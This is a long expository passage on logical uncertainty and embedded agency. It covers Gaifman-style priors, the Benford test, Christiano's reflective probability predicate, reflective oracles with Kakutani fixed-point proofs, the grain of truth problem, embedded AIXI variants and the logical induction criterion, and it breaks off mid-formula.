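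The condition is more useful when the language contains a symbol that the axioms say little about. Let R(n) mean that the nth raven is black. After n + 1 black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is

P(∀x R(x)) / P(R(0) ∧ … ∧ R(n)).

This ratio approaches 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator approaches it. So a reasoner can learn the generalisation from its instances if the Gaifman condition holds for the generalisation and its initial probability is positive. Hutter and colleagues prove that a single probability assignment can meet both conditions for every generalisation that is true in some "separating" model. For statements about numbers, these are roughly the models in which every false generalisation has a counterexample that the language can name.

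They list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose such a model for each, and give the ith model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights ½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. Every sentence on the list has positive probability, and since nonseparating models have no weight, the Gaifman condition holds. But no algorithm can produce the list, so the construction shows only that such an assignment exists.

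The construction also cannot give positive probability to every consistent sentence, as Demski's prior does. PA + □⊥ is consistent, but all its models are nonstandard, so the Gaifman condition forces P(□⊥) = 0. Demski's process cannot distinguish standard from nonstandard models, so it sometimes draws □⊥ and keeps it.

### True sentences with low probability

For limit-computable beliefs, one might require only the first step of the Gaifman condition, that every true Π1 sentence, such as "PA is consistent", gets probability 1 in the limit. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved at a July 2013 workshop. Given some plausible coherence properties, any computable method whose probabilities converge to 1 on all true Π1 sentences gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

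The diagonal lemma gives a short proof of a result of this kind. Suppose a program outputs a probability Pₜ(φ) for each sentence φ at each stage t. Suppose these converge to a coherent assignment P, and P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Choose a small number ε, say one in a thousand, and let Z be a sentence for which PA proves

Z ↔ ∀s ∃t > s (Pₜ(⌜Z⌝) < ε).

Z is equivalent to the claim that its own probability falls below ε at infinitely many stages. This is a Π2 sentence.

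1. Suppose Z is false. Then there is a stage s after which Pₜ(Z) is always at least ε. For this particular s, that is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1.
2. PA proves that this Π1 sentence implies ¬Z. So P(Z) = 0.
3. But if Pₜ(Z) is at least ε at every stage after s, its limit P(Z) is at least ε too, which is a contradiction. So Z is true.
4. Since Z is true, Pₜ(Z) is below ε infinitely often, and its limit P(Z) is at most ε.

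The theorem rules out a general policy of trusting every Π1 generalisation that passes all tests while remaining reasonable about everything else. Demski's prior avoids this result only because it does not give all true Π1 sentences probability 1. Many ordinary conjectures are Π2, including the twin prime conjecture that for every n there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. The theorem does not imply that a reasoner would misjudge these, since Z is constructed specifically to make P fail.

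### From coherent limits to good guesses

Since coherence is uncomputable and too strong, researchers turned to programs whose probabilities improve with time. Requiring only that the probabilities converge to a coherent assignment isn't enough, because a program could give the claim "this computation returns 7" any probability until the computation finishes, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

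Starting with a computable prior and updating it by Bayes' rule on each new theorem does not help either. *An Untrollable Mathematician* cites an earlier result that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can drive such a reasoner's beliefs up and down as often as they like, without telling it anything false. A later prior avoids this, and the reasoner's beliefs converge to values that depend only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order.

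Jeremy Hahn, who wrote up a MIRI workshop on these priors, thought Demski's was the closest to satisfactory but found that it fails to learn a frequency such as 90%. If 90% of the numbers tested so far have some property, and nothing else is known, a sensible reasoner would give the next number about a 90% chance of having it.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turned this demand into a test. It uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. Nobody is ever likely to know the third number's first digit. Benford's law provably holds for the powers of 3 as a whole, so the proportion of them that begin with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. To pass the test, a program must give the sentences "the nth number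 in the sequence begins with a 1" probabilities that approach log₁₀ 2, within a time limit far too short to compute the digits.

A programmer could simply write log₁₀ 2 into the program, so the generalised test covers every sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks, to a time-limited observer, like the tosses of a biased coin. Suppose a program k bits long picks out some of the sentences within the time limit, and consider the first m that it picks. In an "irreducible pattern" with probability p, the proportion of these that are provable differs from p by less than

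c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where c is the same for all programs and all m from 3 upwards. Independent tosses of a coin with bias p would stay within this margin for some c, with probability 1. The program must give the sentences probabilities that approach p. That the Benford sentences form such a pattern is an assumption, although a natural one.

To choose a probability P for the current sentence, the algorithm that passes the test compares the sentence with earlier ones that the algorithm has had time to settle. It tests each candidate P against short programs Y, each of which selects a class of sentences that includes the current one. A second program, X, may narrow the class further. P is accepted if, for every such Y, some short X brings the proportion of provable sentences in the class close to P. A longer Y needs a larger discrepancy to rule out P, so an elaborate selection that fits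 the past by luck has little influence.

This design relies on time limits and the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random averages stray from the expected value, rather than on models, so its connection with coherence is weak. If one keeps adding pairs of negation signs to the front of a provable sentence, the algorithm's probabilities for the resulting sentences approach 1, because the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. For an undecided sentence, Garrabrant and colleagues could not tell whether the probabilities converge. They left open whether any program both passes the generalised test and converges to a coherent assignment.

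*Inductive Coherence*, from 2016, starts from the coherent side. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a program gives φ at stage n. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a machine can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues call M inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0.
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence φₙ is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence implies the next.
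- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

If φₙ is any quickly computable sequence of theorems, and ψₙ and χₙ are both ⊥, then the first and third conditions imply that Mₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. This holds even if the shortest proof of φₙ is too long for any program to find by stage n, so M comes to assign theorems probabilities near 1 before it can prove them. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is also quickly computable, so M converges to a coherent assignment.

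To satisfy the conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's process so that it draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program outputs a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the whole list joins the theory if it is consistent with it. Some program lists all the theorems φₙ, and once the process draws it, they all join together, whereas Demski's process would have to draw each one separately. This is how M can assign the theorems high probability before their proofs are found. The guarantee concerns the stage at which M's probabilities reflect the pattern, and a single stage may take exponential time or longer.

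Inductive coherence does not address whether probabilities match frequencies. A reasoner that cannot compute the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π should assign probability 10% to the digit being a 7, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect every inductively coherent M to do this. The Benford algorithm would approach 10% on such questions if the digits form an irreducible pattern, but it was not known to be coherent in the limit. In 2016 it was still unclear how to combine the two approaches. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve requirements for a good reasoner, including coherence in the limit and the learning of frequencies, and reports that logical induction satisfies all twelve.

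## Probabilities that refer to themselves: truth predicates and reflective oracles

By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic contains its own truth predicate. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a theory can come close to this by using a predicate for probability instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. In 2015, reflective oracles applied a similar idea to programs that predict each other. Both approaches avoid paradox by allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 where a self-referential sentence or program would have no consistent true-or-false answer. The proofs that suitable probabilities exist use fixed-point theorems from topology.

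### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

Every continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is a point x where f(x) = x. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line y = x, because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) is at most 1. The graph has no jumps, so it meets the diagonal at some point. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to every continuous function from a non-empty compact convex subset of finite-dimensional Euclidean space to itself. A subset of this space is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

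Without continuity the theorem fails. Let f(x) be 1 when x is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The graph jumps over the diagonal, and f has no fixed point. Kakutani's theorem covers such cases by letting a function return a set of values. Fill the jump with a vertical line:

- F(x) = {1} if x < ½
- F(x) = [0, 1] if x = ½
- F(x) = {0} if x > ½

The graph of F crosses the diagonal at ½, so ½ belongs to F(½). Kakutani's theorem guarantees a point x that belongs to F(x) whenever F has a closed graph and assigns to each point of a non-empty compact convex set S a non-empty convex subset of S. A closed graph means that if xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x).

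These theorems show that a fixed point exists but not where it is. There may be several fixed points and no principled way to choose between them. Repeated halving can find a fixed point on an interval but not, in general, on the square. According to *Fixed Point Discussion*, applications of the theorems have the same problems. For example, Kakutani's theorem proves that games have equilibria, but a game may have many of them, and they are hard to compute.

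### A theory that nearly knows its own probabilities

Let T be a theory that can express facts about rational numbers. We add a new symbol, Pr, to its language. Pr(⌜φ⌝) is meant to be the probability of φ, and φ may itself contain Pr. Let P be a coherent probability assignment over T for the sentences of the enlarged language. We describe the function P from outside the theory, while Pr is a symbol inside it, so they differ in the same way as "PA proves φ" and □φ.

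We would like the sentences about Pr to which P gives probability 1 to be correct about P. One might demand that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the 2013 paper, explains why no P meets this demand. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. By the demand, P(G) < 1 if and only if P(Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1) = 1. Since equivalent sentences have the same probability, this means P(G) < 1 if and only if P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

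Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction, the reflection condition:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Here a may be negative and b may exceed 1, so the condition also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1. Because the inequalities are strict, the condition requires P to specify its own values to within any positive margin, but does not require it to specify them exactly.

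To see what this allows, let H be a sentence equivalent to Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½, "my probability is below one half".

1. Suppose P(H) < ½. By the reflection condition, P(Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½) = 1. This sentence is equivalent to H, so P(H) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(H) > ½. Then P(Pr(⌜H⌝) > ½) = 1. This sentence implies ¬H, so P(H) = 0, which is again a contradiction.
3. So P(H) = ½.

It follows that P gives probability ½ to the sentence Pr(⌜H⌝) < ½, although the true value is exactly ½. P also gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜H⌝) is between 0.499 and 0.501", and to the same sentence for every narrower interval around ½. In half of the models, weighted by probability, Pr(⌜H⌝) is therefore below ½ by an infinitesimal amount, meaning one smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. Only nonstandard models contain such amounts.

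P therefore also violates the Gaifman condition. For each positive integer n, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence that Pr(⌜H⌝) differs from ½ by less than 1/n. But if this held for every n in the model, Pr(⌜H⌝) would be exactly ½ and H would be false, so the generalisation has probability at most ½.

### The Kakutani argument

To prove that some P meets the reflection condition, we treat whole probability assignments as points in a space.

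1. **The space.** Let A be the set of coherent assignments over T for the enlarged language. Each assignment is an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each sentence, and a sequence of assignments converges if it converges for every sentence. The set of all such lists is compact by a theorem of Andrey Tychonoff. A is a closed part of it, because coherence consists of equations that each mention only a few sentences, so A is compact too. It is convex because the average of two coherent assignments is coherent.
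2. **The set-valued function.** For each Q in A, let F(Q) contain every P in A that meets this requirement: if a < Q(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1. In other words, P takes Q to be the function that Pr stands for. We are looking for a P that belongs to F(P).
3. **F(Q) is non-empty and convex.** Any finite number of these requirements restrict Pr for only finitely many sentences. We can satisfy them in a model of T by letting a finite table of rational numbers define Pr. By compactness, some model satisfies all the requirements at once, and the assignment that gives probability 1 to everything true in that model belongs to F(Q). If two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does their average, so F(Q) is convex.
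4. **The graph is closed.** Suppose Qₙ approaches Q, Pₙ approaches P, and each Pₙ belongs to F(Qₙ). If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all large n. For these n, Pₙ gives probability 1 to a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, and therefore so does P. The strict inequalities are essential here. If Q(φ) were allowed to equal a, every Qₙ(φ) could lie just below a, and nothing would follow about Pₙ.
5. **The fixed point.** An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a P that belongs to F(P).

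For the sentence H alone, the graph of F is the one with the vertical line at ½. Every P in F(Q) has P(H) = 1 if Q(H) is below ½, and P(H) = 0 if Q(H) is above ½. If Q(H) is exactly ½, P(H) can be anything from 0 to 1.

The sentence H shows that P can take values other than 0 and 1. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* had guessed that it could not, and that the theorem was therefore trivial. The same commenter made a better objection, that nobody had shown P to be definable in the original language, and the Kakutani argument does not define it.

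### Probability 1 for false sentences

The sentence G, which broke the two-way demand, also shows that P is unsound. G is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 1. If P(G) were below 1, the reflection condition would give P(Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1) = 1, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Hence P(G) = 1, which makes G false, so P gives probability 1 to a false sentence about P.

One might excuse this as an infinitesimal error, since in almost every model Pr(⌜G⌝) falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. Fallenstein showed that the errors can matter more, because the system has the procrastination paradox. Suppose that each agent in an endless sequence presses a button unless a later agent is certain to do so. Let Bₙ be the sentence that agent n or a later agent presses it. The diagonal lemma lets us define the agents so that

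agent n presses the button ↔ Pr(⌜Bₙ₊₁⌝) < 1.

A short argument then shows what P predicts.

1. Suppose P(Bₙ) < 1 for some n. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, P(Bₙ₊₁) < 1 too.
2. By the reflection condition, P(Pr(⌜Bₙ₊₁⌝) < 1) = 1. So P gives probability 1 to "agent n presses the button", and therefore to Bₙ, which contradicts step 1.
3. So P(Bₙ) = 1 for every n. If the agents use P itself, none of them ever presses the button. But P(B₀) = 1, so P is certain that one of them does.

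P is still coherent, but it is unsound in the same way as the repaired waterfall of theories, which proves that somebody will press the button when nobody does. B₀ is true in the models to which P gives weight, but with probability 1 a model differs from the intended one, because either the agent that presses has a nonstandard number or some Pr(⌜Bₙ₊₁⌝) is infinitesimally below 1. The agents' rule treats 1 and values just below 1 differently, so an infinitesimal error leads to a false prediction.

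P also assigns probability 0 to the sentence E that Pr is coherent and meets the reflection condition. Suppose that E holds and that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. By reflection and coherence inside the theory, Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, a contradiction. So E implies ¬G. Since P(G) = 1, it follows that P(E) = 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* derives an impossibility result of this kind, which strengthens the original paper's observation that P(E) cannot be 1.

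Philosophers have tried other approaches. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, giving some sentences a range of possible probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1, instead of an exact value. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) starts from the paradox that a theory of truth cannot consistently include both the rule "if φ is true, then φ" and the rule "from a proof of φ, infer that φ is true". Christiano's system weakens the probabilistic version of the second rule. If P(φ) = 1, then P gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜φ⌝) > r for every rational r below 1, such as 0.999, but not necessarily to Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1.

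### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that call the oracle, so it would not help two such programs predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions about programs that call it, because it may answer some questions at random.

The programs in question can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A question to O consists of a program M, which may also consult O, and a rational number p. Suppose that M always halts and returns 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it answers every such question as follows:

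| Probability that M returns 1 | Answer to the question (M, p) |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Yes |
| Less than p | No |
| Exactly p | Either, possibly at random |

A liar program M queries the oracle about whether M returns 1 with probability greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below ½, M would return 1 with probability above ½, so the oracle would always have to answer "yes" and x would be 1. If x were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer "no" and x would be 0. The only consistent value is x = ½, where the graph of F crosses the diagonal.

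The proof that reflective oracles exist again uses Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions. A point in the space consists of two lists: the probability of a "yes" to each question, and the probability that each program returns 1. The set-valued function is defined so that, at a fixed point, the answers agree with the output probabilities and the output probabilities agree with one step of computation, which makes the fixed point a reflective oracle. For example, if a program starts by tossing a fair coin, its probability of returning 1 must be the average of the probabilities after heads and after tails.

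The definition extends to programs that may run forever. The oracle must answer "yes" if M returns 1 with probability above p, and "no" if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. In all other cases it may answer either way. In effect, the oracle assigns an output of 0 or 1 to the runs that never end.

### From an oracle to a Nash equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose the better of two actions, 0 and 1. Suppose that a program W(a) describes what happens if the agent takes action a, and that a function u gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that runs W(1) and W(0) and then returns 1 with probability

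(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The overall probability that E returns 1 is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore asks the oracle (E, ½), and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". In an example by Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, so the agent takes the $20. This agent is not vulnerable to spurious proofs, because W specifies the result of each action. But the designer has to supply W, whereas the proof-based agents in the five-and-ten problem were supposed to work out the consequences of their actions themselves.

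Suppose two such agents play Matching Pennies. Each chooses heads (action 1) or tails (action 0). The Matcher wins if the choices are the same and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Let s be the probability that the Matcher chooses heads, and t the probability that the Mismatcher does.

For the Matcher, heads wins with probability t and tails with probability 1 − t. Its program E therefore returns 1 with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t. A similar calculation for the Mismatcher gives 1 − s. The oracle's rules then fix each player's move:

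| Situation | Move |
|---|---|
| t > ½ | The Matcher chooses heads |
| t < ½ | The Matcher chooses tails |
| s > ½ | The Mismatcher chooses tails |
| s < ½ | The Mismatcher chooses heads |

If s is above ½, the Mismatcher always chooses tails, so t = 0. The Matcher then always chooses tails too, so s = 0, which is a contradiction. If s is below ½, then t = 1 and so s = 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore s = ½, and t = ½ as well, because any other value of t would make s equal to 0 or 1.

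These probabilities are the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The randomness in the programs' moves comes only from the oracle's answers to questions whose true answer is exactly ½. For games with any finite number of players and two actions each, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle.

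The oracle therefore also determines which equilibrium the players reach when there are several. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and both win if their choices match. This game has three equilibria: both always choose heads, both always choose tails, or each chooses at random with probability ½. Each equilibrium corresponds to a different reflective oracle. Sharing an oracle lets the players coordinate without communicating.

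Agents that share an oracle still defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent evaluates its two actions while holding the other's behaviour fixed, and defecting scores one point more. Each therefore defects even against an exact copy of itself, whereas FairBot cooperates with its copy.

### Finding an oracle by trial and error

Kakutani's theorem gives no procedure for computing a reflective oracle's answer to even one question, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The algorithm searches a tree of partial oracles.

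1. List all possible questions. A partial oracle at level k gives each of the first k questions a probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. A machine can check a partial oracle in finite time. It runs the programs in the first k questions for k steps each, with the partial oracle's answers, and stops any run that asks a later question. If the outputs so far already conflict with the answers, it rejects the partial oracle.
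3. The search moves down the tree, from each partial oracle to an acceptable one at the next level that nearly agrees with it. When there is none, it goes back up and tries another branch.
4. A reflective oracle exists, so its rounded versions form an endless acceptable branch. Each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions, so the search changes its mind at each level only finitely often.
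5. The choices settle, level by level, on a sequence of partial oracles that converges to a reflective oracle.

Step 4 relies on Kakutani's theorem, since without it the tree might have no endless branch.

The same method answers the objection that Christiano's P might not be definable. If an assignment violates coherence or the reflection condition, finitely many approximate values are enough to detect the violation. A tree search therefore finds a limit-computable P, which can be defined by a formula of arithmetic.

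Reflective oracles give less information than their definition suggests, which makes it less surprising that a limit-computable one can answer questions about programs that use it. Consider a program that runs another program e and returns 1 if e halts. If e halts, the oracle must answer "yes" when asked whether this program returns 1 with probability above ½. If e never halts, the oracle may answer "yes" or "no", so a "yes" doesn't show that e halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting with the help of every reflective oracle. A particular oracle may still contain extra information in the answers that the definition leaves open. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

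### The grain of truth problem

In a repeated game, a Bayesian player can start with a prior over the other players' policies and learn from what they do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if every player responds optimally and every player's prior gives positive probability, called a "grain of truth", to the policies the others actually follow. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which policies in the class the others follow.

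Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider the policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect for ever", with t possibly infinite. A Bayesian who is uncertain which of these the opponent follows cooperates until defection seems imminent enough, then defects for ever. This response is also in the class, so two such Bayesians have a grain of truth. But if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Larger classes usually fail in the same way, because a Bayesian agent tends to need more computing power than anything it can predict.

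Reflective oracles close this gap. The environments that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle O can simulate include some that contain other agents.

1. A weighted mixture of all these environments is also an environment in the class, because a program with access to O can compute its predictions.
2. For every environment in the class, a program with access to O can follow an optimal policy. It compares two actions by asking O whether a suitable program returns 1 with probability above ½, as in Matching Pennies.
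3. So a Bayesian agent with a prior over the whole class is itself a program with access to O, and can appear in the environments of other agents like it.

The class contains every computable policy, so this solves a very general form of the grain of truth problem. Since O can be limit-computable, the policies can be too, so an ordinary program can approximate them.

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players do not know what game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player in repeated Matching Pennies repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads. The first player wins only two thirds of the rounds, although choosing heads every time would win them all. Both players are Bayesians, but each has a prior that gives high probability to getting nothing forever after any deviation, so neither experiments and learns otherwise.

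Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent samples an environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then samples again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in any computable environment, even if the players don't know it at first. But the policies need not be good responses in situations that never arise, since the players have no experience of them.

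### Embedded versions of AIXI

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world, and one obvious repair is to have it predict its actions and observations together as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts a sequence by mixing all computable hypotheses and giving more weight to those with short programs. (Some hypotheses may stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1.)

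Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. They use the predictions of joint AIXI's predictor to construct a sequence of actions for which the predictor never becomes reliable, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations approaches 0. If one rescales the predictions so that they always add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter leave open what happens in random environments. They also point out that joint AIXI might never choose the harmful sequence of actions, so the theorem does not show that the agent itself fails.

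Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle does not have this problem. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower and an upper bound for the probability that the next bit is a 1, and suppose the process that generates the bits respects these bounds. Let dₜ be the distance between the prediction at step t and the permitted interval. Then

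2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, and C is a constant. So dₜ approaches 0 with probability 1. At steps where the rule has nothing to say, the bounds are 0 and 1, and the bits can be as complicated as one likes.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's predictions everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is one of those the predictor mixes over, so its advantage over the predictor is bounded. Suppose the rule is that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, and that the bound is 20 bits. Then the probabilities the predictor gives to the correct even-numbered bits multiply to at least 2⁻²⁰. It can therefore give a probability of ½ or less to at most 20 of these bits, even if an adversary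 uses its predictions to choose all the odd-numbered bits.

If the rule gives exact probabilities for certain bits, the predictions for those bits also converge to those probabilities with probability 1. Kusum notes that the corresponding question about ordinary Solomonoff induction with rescaled predictions remains open. Another theorem shows that one can choose a predictor whose predictions contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class and no hypothesis outside it.

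*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also studies games. It proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for programs with any finite set of outputs, whereas Leike and colleagues had worked with the outputs 0 and 1. It also constructs a class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements.

In these results about games, agents predict others but still treat their own actions as free choices. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions. They start with a prior over entire universes that include the agent itself, and reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth. The main convergence theorem is that agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" to within any ε > 0. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are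 correlated with those of others.

Such beliefs can change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because much of one agent's program can be reused for the other. Under a prior that favours short programs, an agent's policy is therefore always evidence about its environment. An agent facing its exact copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so cooperate, whereas the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect. Proponents of evidential and causal decision theory dispute whether this is rational, because evidential decision theory counts such evidence in an action's favour and causal decision theory counts only the action's effects.

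Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. They see its unbounded computing power as its main limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* acknowledges that it is hard to justify the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle. As the coordination game shows, the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the players reach, so players with different oracles may expect different equilibria.

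The procrastination paradox also arises with reflective oracles, as it does in Christiano's logic. When the agents in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* consult an oracle, its only consistent answer is that somebody will press the button, even if nobody does. Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents' goals so that sufficiently late actions make very little difference, and then trying to prove that the agents choose well.

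### Logic, computability and topology

The probability predicate requires more logic than reflective oracles do, though neither uses provability logic. For the probability predicate, the reader needs the diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem to see why exact self-knowledge is impossible, the compactness theorem to show that F(Q) is non-empty, and some familiarity with nonstandard models to interpret the infinitesimal errors. For reflective oracles, the reader needs the recursion theorem, which lets programs refer to each other, and the definition of limit-computability, which is enough to follow the tree search.

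Both existence proofs use topology that introductory logic courses don't usually teach: infinite products, closed graphs and Kakutani's theorem. This can hold up newcomers. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the logic in detail but only sketches the existence proof, because its writer had not yet learned the topology. Logicians have one advantage, since the compactness theorem is itself a topological statement: the space of complete theories is compact.

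## Logical induction

The reasoners in the previous section need an oracle or a fixed point that no program can compute exactly. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses probabilities that a program can compute and keeps revising them forever. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices must be such that no fast program can make unlimited money by trading at them while risking only a limited amount. This condition implies both coherence in the limit and the learning of frequencies, which earlier algorithms had achieved only separately.

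### The criterion

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite list Dₙ of sentences on each day n and never removes one. For example, Dₙ can contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A market is a program that, on each day n, gives every sentence φ a rational price Pₙ(φ) from 0 to 1.

A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes all of Dₙ true and treats "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" correctly, but it need not treat the quantifiers correctly. On day 1, a plausible world may make "every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes" true and "8 is a sum of two primes" false. Such a world stops being plausible once the process has listed theorems that connect or settle the two sentences. Because plausibility doesn't depend on treating the quantifiers correctly, a machine can use a truth table to find which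 combinations of truth values are still plausible for any finite set of sentences.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that determines how many shares of certain sentences to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. The formula may use addition, multiplication, maxima and a restricted form of division, so the number of shares traded is a continuous function of the prices. Every trade takes place at the market price.

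In any world, a trader's net value is its cash plus $1 for each share it holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without owning it. Consider these values on every day and in every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the values never fall below some fixed limit but rise above every limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

> A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

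Suppose a trader deals only in a single sentence φ. Each day it buys one share if the price is 60 cents or less, none if the price is 80 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction of a share in between. Suppose also that the deductive process lists φ on day 4.

| Day | Price | Shares bought | Total shares | Total spent | Net value if φ is false | Net value if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
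| 1 | $0.50 | 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.70 | 0.5 | 1.5 | $0.85 | −$0.85 | $0.65 |
| 3 | $0.60 | 1 | 2.5 | $1.45 | −$1.45 | $1.05 |
| 4 | $0.60 | 1 | 3.5 | $2.05 | Not plausible | $1.45 |
| 5 | $0.60 | 1 | 4.5 | $2.65 | Not plausible | $1.85 |

If the price stayed at 60 cents, the trader would gain 40 cents a day forever and its net value would never fall below −$1.45, so it would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the price has to rise until this trader stops making money, and similar traders with higher thresholds push the price towards $1. If the process never settled φ, the same purchases would not count as exploitation, because the trader's net value in worlds where φ is false would fall by 60 cents a day without limit.

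A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ ψ but decides neither φ nor ψ, and a trader pays $5 in total for 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents. Once the process lists φ ∨ ψ, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### A price that no trade can beat

Suppose the market knows a trader's strategy for today but has not yet set today's prices. For a single sentence, let T(p) be the number of shares the trader buys at price p, with a negative number for sales. Define

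f(p) = p + T(p), cut off at 0 and 1.

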